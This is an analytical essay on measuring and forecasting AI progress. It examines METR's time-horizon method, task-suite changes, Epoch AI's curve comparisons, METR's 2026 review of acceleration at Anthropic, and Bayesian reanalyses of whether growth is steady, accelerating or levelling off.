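The time horizon is useful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is as big a step as going from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced METR's formula with

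log odds of success = α − β*f*(log *t*)

Here α is the model's ability, *t* is the human time, and *f* converts human time into difficulty for AI. METR's method makes *f* a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian used a spline, a curve that can bend to fit the data, and required only that it never fall. Their version predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than the straight line did, by all twelve scores they calculated.

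The fitted curve is close to straight for most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where human time is a poor predictor of how hard a task is for AI. A model that can do three-minute tasks needs only slightly more ability to do 30-minute tasks, but much more to go from 30-minute tasks to five-hour ones.

METR's recordings of its human testers suggest one possible reason. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, testers spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This makes the task take longer for a person without making it much harder for an AI.

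The best models crossed the flat stretch around the time reasoning models arrived. By Lee's figures, GPT-4 stood at four minutes in March 2023 and o1 at 40 minutes in December 2024. Someone who takes the minutes literally could credit the new training method with the whole tenfold gain, when part of it reflects the tasks METR happened to have.

METR's chart is less distorted than this suggests. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the models' abilities, the α values, without converting them into minutes. After rescaling, these matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (*R*² = 0.996), because METR's straight line cuts through the flat stretch and each model's estimate uses its results across the whole suite. The chart is therefore a good record of general ability on these tasks, though its labels in minutes are unreliable in the middle. For the strongest models, the straight line and the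 spline give nearly the same horizons.

The larger risk comes from tasks that METR adds later. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising in a straight line for tasks longer than 30 hours. If difficulty levels off again between, say, 50 and 200 hours, the measured horizon could rise rapidly through that range while ability grows at its usual pace. If difficulty rises steeply instead, the same growth in ability would look like a slowdown.

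### Errors in the trend

METR's defenders usually reply that such errors affect every horizon equally and so don't change the doubling time. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, a systematic error as large as the usual spread between human testers changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

Witkin objects that the errors differ between tasks. METR recruited its testers mainly through its staff's professional networks, had about three successful attempts per task in the original suite, and paid by the hour, with bonuses for speed. The testers also lacked context, and METR found that its own engineers solved problems from its code 5 to 18 times faster. Witkin suspects that expertise saves more time on long tasks than on short ones, since a ten-second task requires little expertise. If so, METR overestimates how long experts need by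 more on long tasks than on short ones, and real growth is slower than the chart shows.

His conclusion that the graph cannot be saved goes too far. Suppose METR has overestimated the length of its longest tasks by a factor of two but got the short ones right. This adds one false doubling to the record. The measured horizon has doubled about fourteen times since 2019, so thirteen of those doublings would be real and the true doubling time would be 8% longer than the measured one. A forecaster who uses only the last four doublings has three real ones, so her doubling time should be a third longer. The error would hardly affect the long-run trend, but it could account for much of a recent speed-up.

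Kwa accepts a version of this point. He stands by the long-run trend but repeats his colleague Tom Cunningham's warning that, because most of the longer tasks have no human timings, a systematic error in their lengths could lead METR to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025. ErnestScribbler describes one possible bias that he couldn't test with the public data. METR may have given harder tasks to stronger testers, which would shorten the recorded times of long tasks and hide some of the growth.

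### A record with one main source

Errors in METR's data would be less of a problem for forecasters if other groups had independently measured the same models. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) checked how often this has happened. He collected public records on 62 AI systems up to August 2026 and looked for the data a forecast would need.

He had wanted to relate time horizons to training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. This would help a forecaster predict how an expected slowdown in chip spending would affect capabilities. Compute estimates exist for 43 of the systems and METR horizons for 26, but only seven have both. Companies that keep their models closed have mostly stopped disclosing compute, and METR's horizons cover none of the 35 systems in his sample whose weights are public. The seven come from a narrow period, so a line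 fitted to them couldn't separate the effect of compute from that of better training methods.

Of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's record, 52 (73%) came from METR's current suite. By a standard measure of concentration, that is equivalent to having fewer than two equally large sources. Costa chose his systems partly for the compute analysis, so the percentage may overstate METR's share of all AI testing, but it fairly describes the evidence behind forecasts based on time horizons.

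Costa also compared METR's old and new suites, using seven models METR had tested on both. If the new suite had changed every horizon by the same percentage, a plot of the new values against the old on logarithmic scales would have a slope of 1. He found a slope of 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. Each doubling on the old suite therefore corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, so a doubling time of seven months on the old suite would become 5.8 months on the new one, even with no change in the models.

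This matters because METR's current series keeps the old values for its earliest models, so the trend could steepen by about a fifth where the two suites meet just because the suite changed. The new suite may well be better, since it has more long tasks, in which case the old one understated growth. Seven models are too few to settle the question. The slope ranged from 1.13 to 1.28 depending on which model Costa left out, and he calculates that reliably detecting a 10% departure would take about 31 models tested on both suites.

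### METR's November 2026 update

METR has since extended its tests again. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates public models on skills relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR expects to take people far longer than the original ones. The doubling time is now about 3.6 months. That fits the recent trend, but Nguyen and Fithian warn that the scale may bend for longer tasks.

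The update also includes tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design evaluations, and they failed completely. It also asked them to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results. He said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

Developers train models by reinforcement learning, in which a program marks each attempt and the model learns from the successes. This works well for coding and mathematics because a program can mark the work, as it could for METR's original tasks. Kwa points out that any task a program can mark can also be used for training, so a benchmark has to be more realistic than the developers' own training tasks to avoid overstating real-world ability. That is hard for a small non-profit to achieve. Tests of judgement avoid this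 problem, but people have to mark them and may disagree.

It is also expensive to measure how long people take to complete long tasks. According to Witkin, METR paid its testers $50 to $100 an hour before bonuses. At that rate, one attempt at a task of one working month (167 hours) costs about $8,000 to $17,000, and thirty such tasks with four attempts each would cost between one and two million dollars. Each attempt would also take at least a month, and a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows by about a fifth in a month.

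Even with more money, it would be unclear what should count as a person's time on such a task. METR's tasks are self-contained, but people who work on something for months usually talk to colleagues and get feedback from a manager. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone or only with the usual supervision. None of the tasks used to measure the horizons he was discussing involved repeated contact with a person, so the results can't show which is true.

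### Benchmarks and work inside AI companies

Measuring AI on real work avoids some of these problems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often coding agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step work on a computer) completed research tasks at the company on their own. From March to October 2026, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

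Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, 35% when launching them, and 25% when writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) also gives success rates of 69% for communication and 58% for analysis, and reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

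In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that benchmarks overstate how much real research work AI can do. He puts the 80% horizon for in-house research at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implies.

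The gap in level is real, but much of it is to be expected given METR's method. METR's testers came to their tasks without context, while OpenAI's researchers know their own code. If experts are 5 to 18 times faster, as METR's engineers were, a job that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes might take one of METR's testers between one and five hours. That would reduce the 33-fold gap to between twofold and sevenfold. Naam knows about this difference and thinks it is too small to explain the whole gap, which seems right. His benchmark figures also rest on a rule of thumb that every five ECI points double the horizon. They range from six to nine hours, while the highest 80% horizon on the METR chart he shows is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview.

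Differences of this size between kinds of work are common. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks. The 2026 paper *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* applied METR's method to mathematical programming problems. It likewise treats its horizons as summaries of one benchmark, because they depend on the human baseline, the type of task and the mix of attempts.

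Naam's claim about growth is more important for forecasting, and it depends on his choice of the 80% level. OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check. If we treat each band of tasks as a single length (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and put METR's curve through the two success rates, we get these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
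| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At the 50% level, agents improved almost as fast on work inside OpenAI as on the benchmarks, but at the 80% level they hardly improved on that work. The curve became flatter between March and October because agents gained more on long tasks than on short ones. The 80% values are much less certain, since they lie far below the shortest tasks in the calculation.

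Poor measurement can also produce a flat curve. Barry found that errors in task lengths lower 80% horizons, because some tasks counted as short are really long. OpenAI's task lengths are also estimates. The 80% horizon that Naam prefers is therefore less reliable for measuring a trend, though it is more relevant to a manager who wants to delegate work.

OpenAI cautions that its staff may also have changed the mix of work they give agents as the models improved, according to a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The success rates understate progress if researchers now hand over harder tasks of the same length, and overstate it if researchers have learned to choose tasks that suit the agents. OpenAI could check by running its March agents on a sample of October's tasks. METR routinely makes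 this comparison because it gives successive models largely the same tasks. Its suite is therefore a better guide to how fast AI is improving than to how many hours of real work AI can do.

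## Has AI progress sped up, and how sure can anyone be?

The first hint of a speed-up came in March 2025, when Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 104 days from 2024 models alone, about half their long-run figure of seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an article from early 2026, describes the faster figure as speculative because it depended on only six data points.

Six models released within about a year are too few to estimate a growth rate precisely. If a typical quarterly shock is 0.4 of a doubling, four quarters of data give a standard error of 0.2 doublings per quarter. An estimated doubling time of 104 days then has a 95% range of about 70 to 190 days. The seven-month trend (about 210 days) is just outside that range, and slightly larger shocks would widen the range enough to include it.

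### What the starting date does

In January 2026 METR published new doubling times, based on newer models and its enlarged suite of tasks.

| Models included | Original suite | Enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(Intervals in brackets, where METR gives them.)

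With two years of data instead of one, the same rough calculation gives a range of 70 to 120 days around the new estimate of 89. The seven-month trend is far outside that range, so the case for a speed-up became much stronger in ten months.

But some of the change came from the tasks. On the enlarged suite, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. This is the steepening Costa found when he compared the two suites. METR thinks the new suite is better overall but accepts that it measures a slightly different quantity. It also re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, so the two columns don't cover quite the same systems.

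METR's intervals show how much the doubling time might vary if METR drew a new set of tasks. They don't account for chance in which models companies released, which matters most in the shortest window, for which METR gives no interval.

Starting the trend in 2024 also makes growth look faster, because it leaves out a pause in 2023. On the enlarged suite, GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and the version that OpenAI released that November had one of 3.6 minutes. A trend that starts in 2023 includes this pause and still shows faster growth than before. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since then, compared with about every 220 days from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The evidence that progress sped up at all is therefore stronger than the evidence for a doubling time of 89 days.

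The difference has a large effect on forecasts. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. From there, it takes 3.8 doublings to reach 167 hours, or one working month, and 7.4 to reach 2,000 hours, or about one working year.

| Trend | 167 hours | 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 (89 days) | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| Since 2023 (131 days) | June 2027 | September 2028 |
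| Since 2019 (196 days) | February 2028 | January 2030 |

These dates are calculated by extending each trend unchanged from an uncertain starting value, so they are not predictions. Starting from the lowest of the recalculated horizons for Opus 4.6, 5 hours 20 minutes, makes every date three to eight months later. The choice of window matters more, since it moves the date for a one-month horizon by 13 months and the date for a one-year horizon by 26.

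The months since February have not settled which of the three trends is right. Extrapolated to November 2026, the trends give about 100, 50 and 32 hours. All three values are beyond the January suite's 30-hour limit, so that suite can't be used to choose between them. METR's newer tests give a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is between those of the two faster trends.

*METR Time Horizons* accepted that progress had sped up but expected the faster pace to be temporary. It argued that developers got the extra growth by rapidly expanding reinforcement learning from a small base. Once this training takes up a large share of their computing budgets, they can expand it only as fast as those budgets grow, so progress should return to the seven-month trend in 2026 or 2027. Even so, two years at the faster pace would leave horizons about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been. METR's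 3.6-month figure shows no such slowdown yet, although the forecast period has another year left.

### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

Anyone who looks at a chart before choosing a time period to measure can usually find one with a steeper trend. A fairer test is whether a model that includes a speed-up in AI progress predicts later data better than a model without one.

Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, looked for the date of the break and found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) grew 90% faster from April 2024, while METR's time horizons grew 40% faster from October 2024. The two records follow much the same models, yet the dates are six months apart and one speed-up is more than twice the size of the other. April 2024 is also five months before the release of o1-preview, the first prominent reasoning model. Reasoning models may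 still be the main cause of the speed-up, but the dates alone don't establish that.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is the more careful study. It measures capability with the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, and two indexes that Epoch AI made with item response models, much as it makes the ECI. One index is built from several mathematics benchmarks and the other from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code.

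The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, which represents constant progress. Another used two lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. A third was a line whose slope could change once, at a date chosen from the data. The other five steepened over time, some only slightly. The most extreme was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

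To compare the curves, they used expanding-window validation, which works like Farmer and Lafond's backtests except that the stretch of past data grows with each round. For METR's horizons, the first round fitted each curve to models released up to January 2024 and used it to predict the horizons of models released in the following six months. They ranked the curve with the smallest typical error as the best. They had chosen six months as the main forecast length beforehand and also tried shorter and longer ones.

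The broad conclusions held when they prepared the data in several different ways. One version included only models that set a new record, and another included only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A third filled in the days between records with straight lines, so that a burst of releases wouldn't look like faster progress. The conclusions also held when they dropped single observations or short stretches of data to see whether a different curve would fit best.

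Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up since 2023. Across those three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started from a higher level, and their line was two to three times as steep. On WeirdML, the fourth measure, a single straight line predicted best.

This is better evidence than a comparison of windows, because each curve was scored on results that weren't used to fit it. But the test has less data than the number of rounds suggests, because most rounds score the curves on the same few models again. Between January 2024 and the study's publication, METR's series contains at most four six-month periods that don't overlap. The ECI and the mathematics index, whose tests start later, contain at most three each, and WeirdML contains at most two.

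The winning curve also benefited from hindsight. It has a separate line for reasoning models, which a forecaster in January 2024 wouldn't have included because no such models existed. Validation can expose a curve that merely fits noise, but it can't correct for hindsight in the choice of candidates. The forecaster could have used one of the steepening curves, and several of those also did well on each measure. Epoch AI therefore doesn't claim to know the new growth rate precisely. None of the five curves could bend downwards, so the study mainly compares steady growth with accelerating growth.

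The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, which developers have deliberately targeted and which suit reinforcement learning well. WeirdML may be different because it gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't targeted. If so, the speed-up is narrower than the other results suggest. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily miss a real break.

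The label "reasoning model" also covers several changes. Within a few months, developers began to use more computation when models answer questions, expanded reinforcement learning, and trained models to write out long chains of reasoning. Epoch AI's split can't separate the effects of these changes, and some of the changes may have more room to continue than others.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

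From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic from the inside. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free.

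According to METR's description, which Zvi quotes, the rest of the material included records of how efficiently Anthropic trains its models, counts of code written, spending on AI agents, staff surveys, and documents about research that AI systems had done autonomously. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

METR wanted to find out whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any speed-up came from AI. It measured the pace with AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

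The result depends heavily on how one does the analysis.

| Basis of the estimate | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (1.5–2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3–3) |

Estimates from reasonable analyses span a wider range than the statistical interval, and the low end of that range would mean almost no speed-up. The estimate in the last row is a judgement that also draws on the interviews and other internal data. It applies only to well-specified tasks and compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's team had some internal disagreements about the estimate.

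The estimate for all developers is lower than the headline figure, and according to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, which would make the later growth look faster than it was. For example, if the true earlier rate was a third higher than the measured one, the speedup would fall from 1.9 times to 1.4 times. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case its own scores may be the better guide to real progress. METR doesn't determine which explanation is right, and a forecaster interested in AI as a whole has good reason to give the lower estimate more weight.

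Forecasters also have to be careful about combining companies that grow at different rates. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. The combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total sped up largely because Anthropic made up more of it. The trend in a record of the best models can steepen in a similar way when a faster-moving company takes the lead.

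### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. That leaves better ideas from people, help from AI, and other changes in how Anthropic works. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it calls this very uncertain.

The 80% is AI's share of the speed-up, not of all the research. If Anthropic now moves at twice its old pace, AI's contribution is 80% of the increase, or 0.8 times the old pace. Without AI's help, the company would still be moving at 1.2 times its old pace. If the true speed-up is 1.3 times, AI contributes only about 0.24 times the old pace.

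AI probably contributed less to the speed-up at the start than it did later. METR thinks other causes had a large role in late 2025, and Anthropic apparently thought so too. A Hacker News post by andsoitis quotes what seems to be the company's April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, which attributed the faster growth to specific advances that human researchers made without meaningful help from the models of the time. So in METR's account, people started the acceleration and AI later drove most of it. A break-detection method based only on scores would show one continuous stretch of fast growth.

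The most dramatic evidence for AI's role is also the weakest. In informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system, employees with access to the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave the polls very little weight because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. Staff told METR that the gains came mainly from using AI as an assistant and that it had made few fully autonomous contributions so far.

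METR's staff hadn't expected to find a large acceleration. In their report, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, they explain that research tends to have diminishing returns and that progress depends on growing compute, so a company would need a notable increase in some other input to speed up overall. They changed their minds after seeing the internal data, which makes their conclusion more credible than if they had set out to confirm it.

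They also list ways they could be wrong. They may have overstated the acceleration if they gave too little weight to human research, to AECI's focus on tasks a computer can check, or to reasons Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. They may have understated it if some growth rates have risen further in recent months, or if further automation speeds up research again. AECI has also sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

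METR found no clear sign that a shortage of ideas, compute or data would stop progress in the next twelve months. This only weakly supports extending the new trend, because METR's view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the project and it says it isn't confident in its current view.

### One jump or a steeper slope

A sudden improvement can lift every later model by a fixed amount while growth continues at the old rate, or it can raise the growth rate itself. Soon after the improvement, the two cases look the same on a chart.

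This disagreement had already come up over reasoning models. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that METR's 80% horizons seemed to stall after GPT-4, rise quickly as developers expanded reinforcement learning, and then return to the old slope at a higher level after o3, which would be a jump. The 50% horizons showed no such clear slowdown, and Epoch AI's best-fitting model had both a jump and a steeper slope.

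The question of a speedup came up again with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports Anthropic's own estimates of the change in growth, which depend heavily on when the break is assumed to have occurred. If it came at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 index points a year, or 1.86 times the old rate. If it came at Claude Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or 4.28 times the old rate. The second estimate covers only the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so a single model largely determines it.

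We can use the slopes of 15.5 and 28.8 points to work out when the two readings' predictions diverge. Suppose that both readings fit the scores of Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Mythos Preview in April 2026. After that, growth returns to the old slope of 15.5 under the jump reading, while the faster slope of 28.8 continues under the other.

| Points gained since Opus 4.5 | Old trend | One jump | Steeper slope |
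|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 6 | 11 | 11 |
| October 2026 | 13 | 18 | 25 |
| October 2027 | 29 | 34 | 54 |

(An illustration, not a forecast.)

The two readings differ by only seven points in October 2026 but by 20 in October 2027, the same distance as between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on the ECI. Epoch AI's interval for one model, Gemini 3 Pro, is also about seven points wide, from 151.5 to 158.4. One new model could therefore easily mislead, so answering the question will take several.

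Anthropic's three unreleased models supplied them. According to the Indian Express, Anthropic finished training the models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, in July, August to September, and September to October respectively. Zvi reads them as continuing the faster growth rather than falling on a line parallel to the old one. Anthropic had reported an estimated acceleration of 1.7 times with its Haiku 5.5 model. When METR added the newest of Anthropic's models, the estimate rose to 1.9 times.

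The estimate changed only modestly, and METR's interval includes both values. The new models matter more for extending the period of fast progress by half a year, which a one-off jump at Mythos can't easily explain.

They don't rule out several jumps in a row, though. Anthropic trained the three models within about four months, and they may share one new method or one improvement in data. If so, they are closer to one observation than to three. A series of separate advances also looks like a steeper slope while it lasts, but the growth rate falls back if the next advance doesn't arrive. A forecaster extending the slope needs a reason to expect more advances, such as the growing help from AI that METR describes.

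The comparison is also fair only if every model is dated the same way. A company may finish training a model months before releasing it. If a chart places public models at their release dates and internal ones at the end of training, the internal models appear too early and the slope looks too steep. At the old growth rate, a two-month shift equals about 2.6 points, more than a third of the gap between the two readings in October 2026.

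### Who accepts the finding

Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the report that Anthropic had already passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. The forecaster Peter Wildeford stressed that the acceleration is visible only if one counts internal models, which outsiders can't use. Todd had been cautious in his earlier article. After the report, he extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on automation and found that Claude would be leading the company's research in mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Zvi collected these reactions and changed his own view only a little, because he had expected a result like this.

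Zvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Someone who held that view could reasonably move only part of the way to 1.9. Suppose her best guess was 1.2, with a 95% range from 0.8 to 1.8. If she takes METR's interval at face value and weights the two estimates by their precision, she gets about 1.6. Allowing for the spread between different analyses should lower her estimate further.

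Naam found that AI's 80% horizon for research inside OpenAI grew slowly, which is a different reason for doubt. This doesn't contradict METR's estimate, which covers well-specified tasks at another company, but it is evidence against assuming that AI's usefulness in general is growing at the doubled pace.

The redactions have drawn the most complaints. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares two versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said its overall speed-up might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private figures. The two versions are numerically consistent, but a reader of the public one would have assumed a speed-up well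 short of double.

METR reviewed that August report separately in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

For the November assessment, Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public, and METR could disclose that material had been removed and whether its conclusions depended on it. METR's conclusions did depend on the removed material. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make them harder to check, but argued that details of what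 drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster.

Zvi infers that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published index. It may, but METR says that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to put it together. METR also says the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. A forecaster can reasonably treat that judgement as informed testimony that Anthropic's progress has sped up, and use a wide range for how much. McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis, and outsiders will be able to test the three models if Anthropic releases them.

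## Can the data tell steady growth from speeding up or levelling off?

Suppose a forecaster fits two curves to three years of time horizons. One rises by a steady 2.8 doublings a year, while the other has the same average pace over those years but speeds up by 0.6 doublings a year each year. Over the three years of data, the curves never differ by more than 0.45 doublings, which is well inside METR's uncertainty about any single AI model. Three years after the last data point, they are almost six doublings apart, and the accelerating curve gives a horizon nearly 60 times as long as the steady one.

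The gap widens this fast because the effect of a bend grows with the square of the distance from the middle of the record. The last data point is 1.5 years from the middle and the forecast date is 4.5 years from it, so the effect is nine times as large at the forecast date. A bend too small to detect in the data can therefore dominate the forecast. Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves found signs of a speed-up, but it included no curve that can level off.

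### Four curves through the same results

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reanalysed METR's task results for AI models up to GPT-5.2, from December 2025. METR first estimates a horizon for each AI model and then draws a line through the horizons. Moss did both in one step with an item response model. It assumes that a task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a human needs, though two tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. It also assumes that each AI model's ability lies near some curve over time. Moss used a Bayesian method, starting with broad prior ranges for the unknown numbers and narrowing them with the results.

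He tried four curves for ability. If ability grows in a straight line, the horizon grows exponentially, because a task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time it takes.

| Ability curve | Growth of the horizon | Reaches one month | Reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Constant doubling time | Sept 2028 (Mar 2028–May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031–Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | Doubling time shrinks | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027–Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (July 2028–Mar 2032) |
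| Power law | Can bend either way | Jan 2028 (May 2027–Jan 2029) | June 2030 (Dec 2028–Jan 2033) |
| Saturating | Levels off at a ceiling | Almost never | Almost never |

(Mean dates for the 50% horizon, with 95% intervals.)

The 125-year threshold comes from the AI Futures group's forecasts of when AI could automate coding. The linear and quadratic curves reach the one-month horizon ten months apart and the 125-year horizon two years and seven months apart.

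Each interval in the table assumes that its curve is correct. A forecaster who gave the four curves equal weight would put nearly a quarter of her probability on AI never reaching either threshold. For the longer threshold, she would put the rest on dates from 2028 to 2033. Her forecast depends mainly on how she weights the curves, and the data do little to change those weights.

Moss compared the curves with a leave-one-out predictive score. In principle, this means removing one result, fitting the curve to the rest, and recording the probability that the fitted curve gives to the missing result. This is repeated for every result, and the score is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities. The four curves' scores differ by at most about six points, a gap that a single surprising result can produce. For example, if an AI model passes a task that had a 1-in-400 chance of a pass under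 one curve and a nearly 100% chance under another, the first curve scores about six points lower on that result.

The score also has little power to distinguish between the curves. A leave-one-out test normally removes a single result. If it removes one of GPT-5's results, the others still show how capable GPT-5 is, whatever the curve predicts for August 2025. A test that removed all results from the newest AI models would depend much more on the curve, but it would have only a few models to score.

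Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. His estimate of that date barely moved from his prior, so the data contained almost no information about it. The power law, which can bend upwards or downwards, bent upwards when fitted. That doesn't rule out a slowdown, because a power law has to bend the same way throughout. The saturating curve fitted about as well, and it can climb steeply through all the existing data and flatten just afterwards.

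His intervals are too narrow even if the curve is right, as he points out, because he treated the human task times as exact.

Moss also claimed that METR's 80% horizons are roughly ten times too long because tasks of equal length vary so much in difficulty. Thomas Kwa replied that METR's method already captures most of this variation, since it fits each curve to all tasks of a given length, easy and hard. Moss accepted that he had misdescribed the method. For a model Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes and Moss's was about five. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and got values about twice METR's.

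That dispute is about the level of the horizons, and its effect on dates depends on the curve. Moss calculated 80% horizons both for a task of average difficulty and for a randomly chosen task. With the randomly chosen task, the one-month horizon arrives 20 months later on the linear curve but only 11 months later on the quadratic, because a faster-growing curve takes less time to make up the difference.

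### What the older models add

Kwa also objected that Moss had left out METR's earlier data, which goes back to GPT-2 in 2019. He expected most of the curves to fit those years badly. He guessed that a straight line and a power law with a slight upward bend would fit the whole period best.

The old data limit how sharply the curve can bend, but they are also evidence against a straight line at the recent pace. Moss's linear curve has a doubling time of 4.3 months. At that pace, counting back from GPT-4o's nine minutes, GPT-2 would have had a horizon of about a fiftieth of a second, a hundredth of METR's estimate of two seconds. A single line can fit the full record only if the doubling time is about seven months, which is too slow a pace for the models since 2024.

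When Moss refitted all four curves to the full record, their scores were even closer, within about three points of each other. He found a kink around Claude 3.5 Sonnet that no single smooth curve followed well. He still preferred only the newer data, because he doubted that models from before the kink help forecast what comes after it.

Tomas Korenblit, a data science student, then fitted two straight lines that meet at a date chosen from the data. The break fell in early 2024, and the slope rose from 0.41 to 3.14. He compared this model with the single line by stacking, which looks for the mixture of the two models that best predicts left-out results. The broken line got 64% of the weight, which he called "a lean, not a clear win" because the two models fitted almost equally well. The nearly eightfold increase in slope is also far larger than METR's doubling times suggest. The flat stretch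 between the two versions of GPT-4 in 2023 may explain part of it.

Earlier data gave mixed evidence of a bend in the trend. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues found a faster rate using only the 2024 models, but when they left out the shortest tasks, the rate for 2023–2025 was within 11% of the rate for the whole period. Part of the bend may come from the change of task suite. When METR combined its old estimates for the earliest models with its new estimates, the points fit a straight line slightly less well than before.

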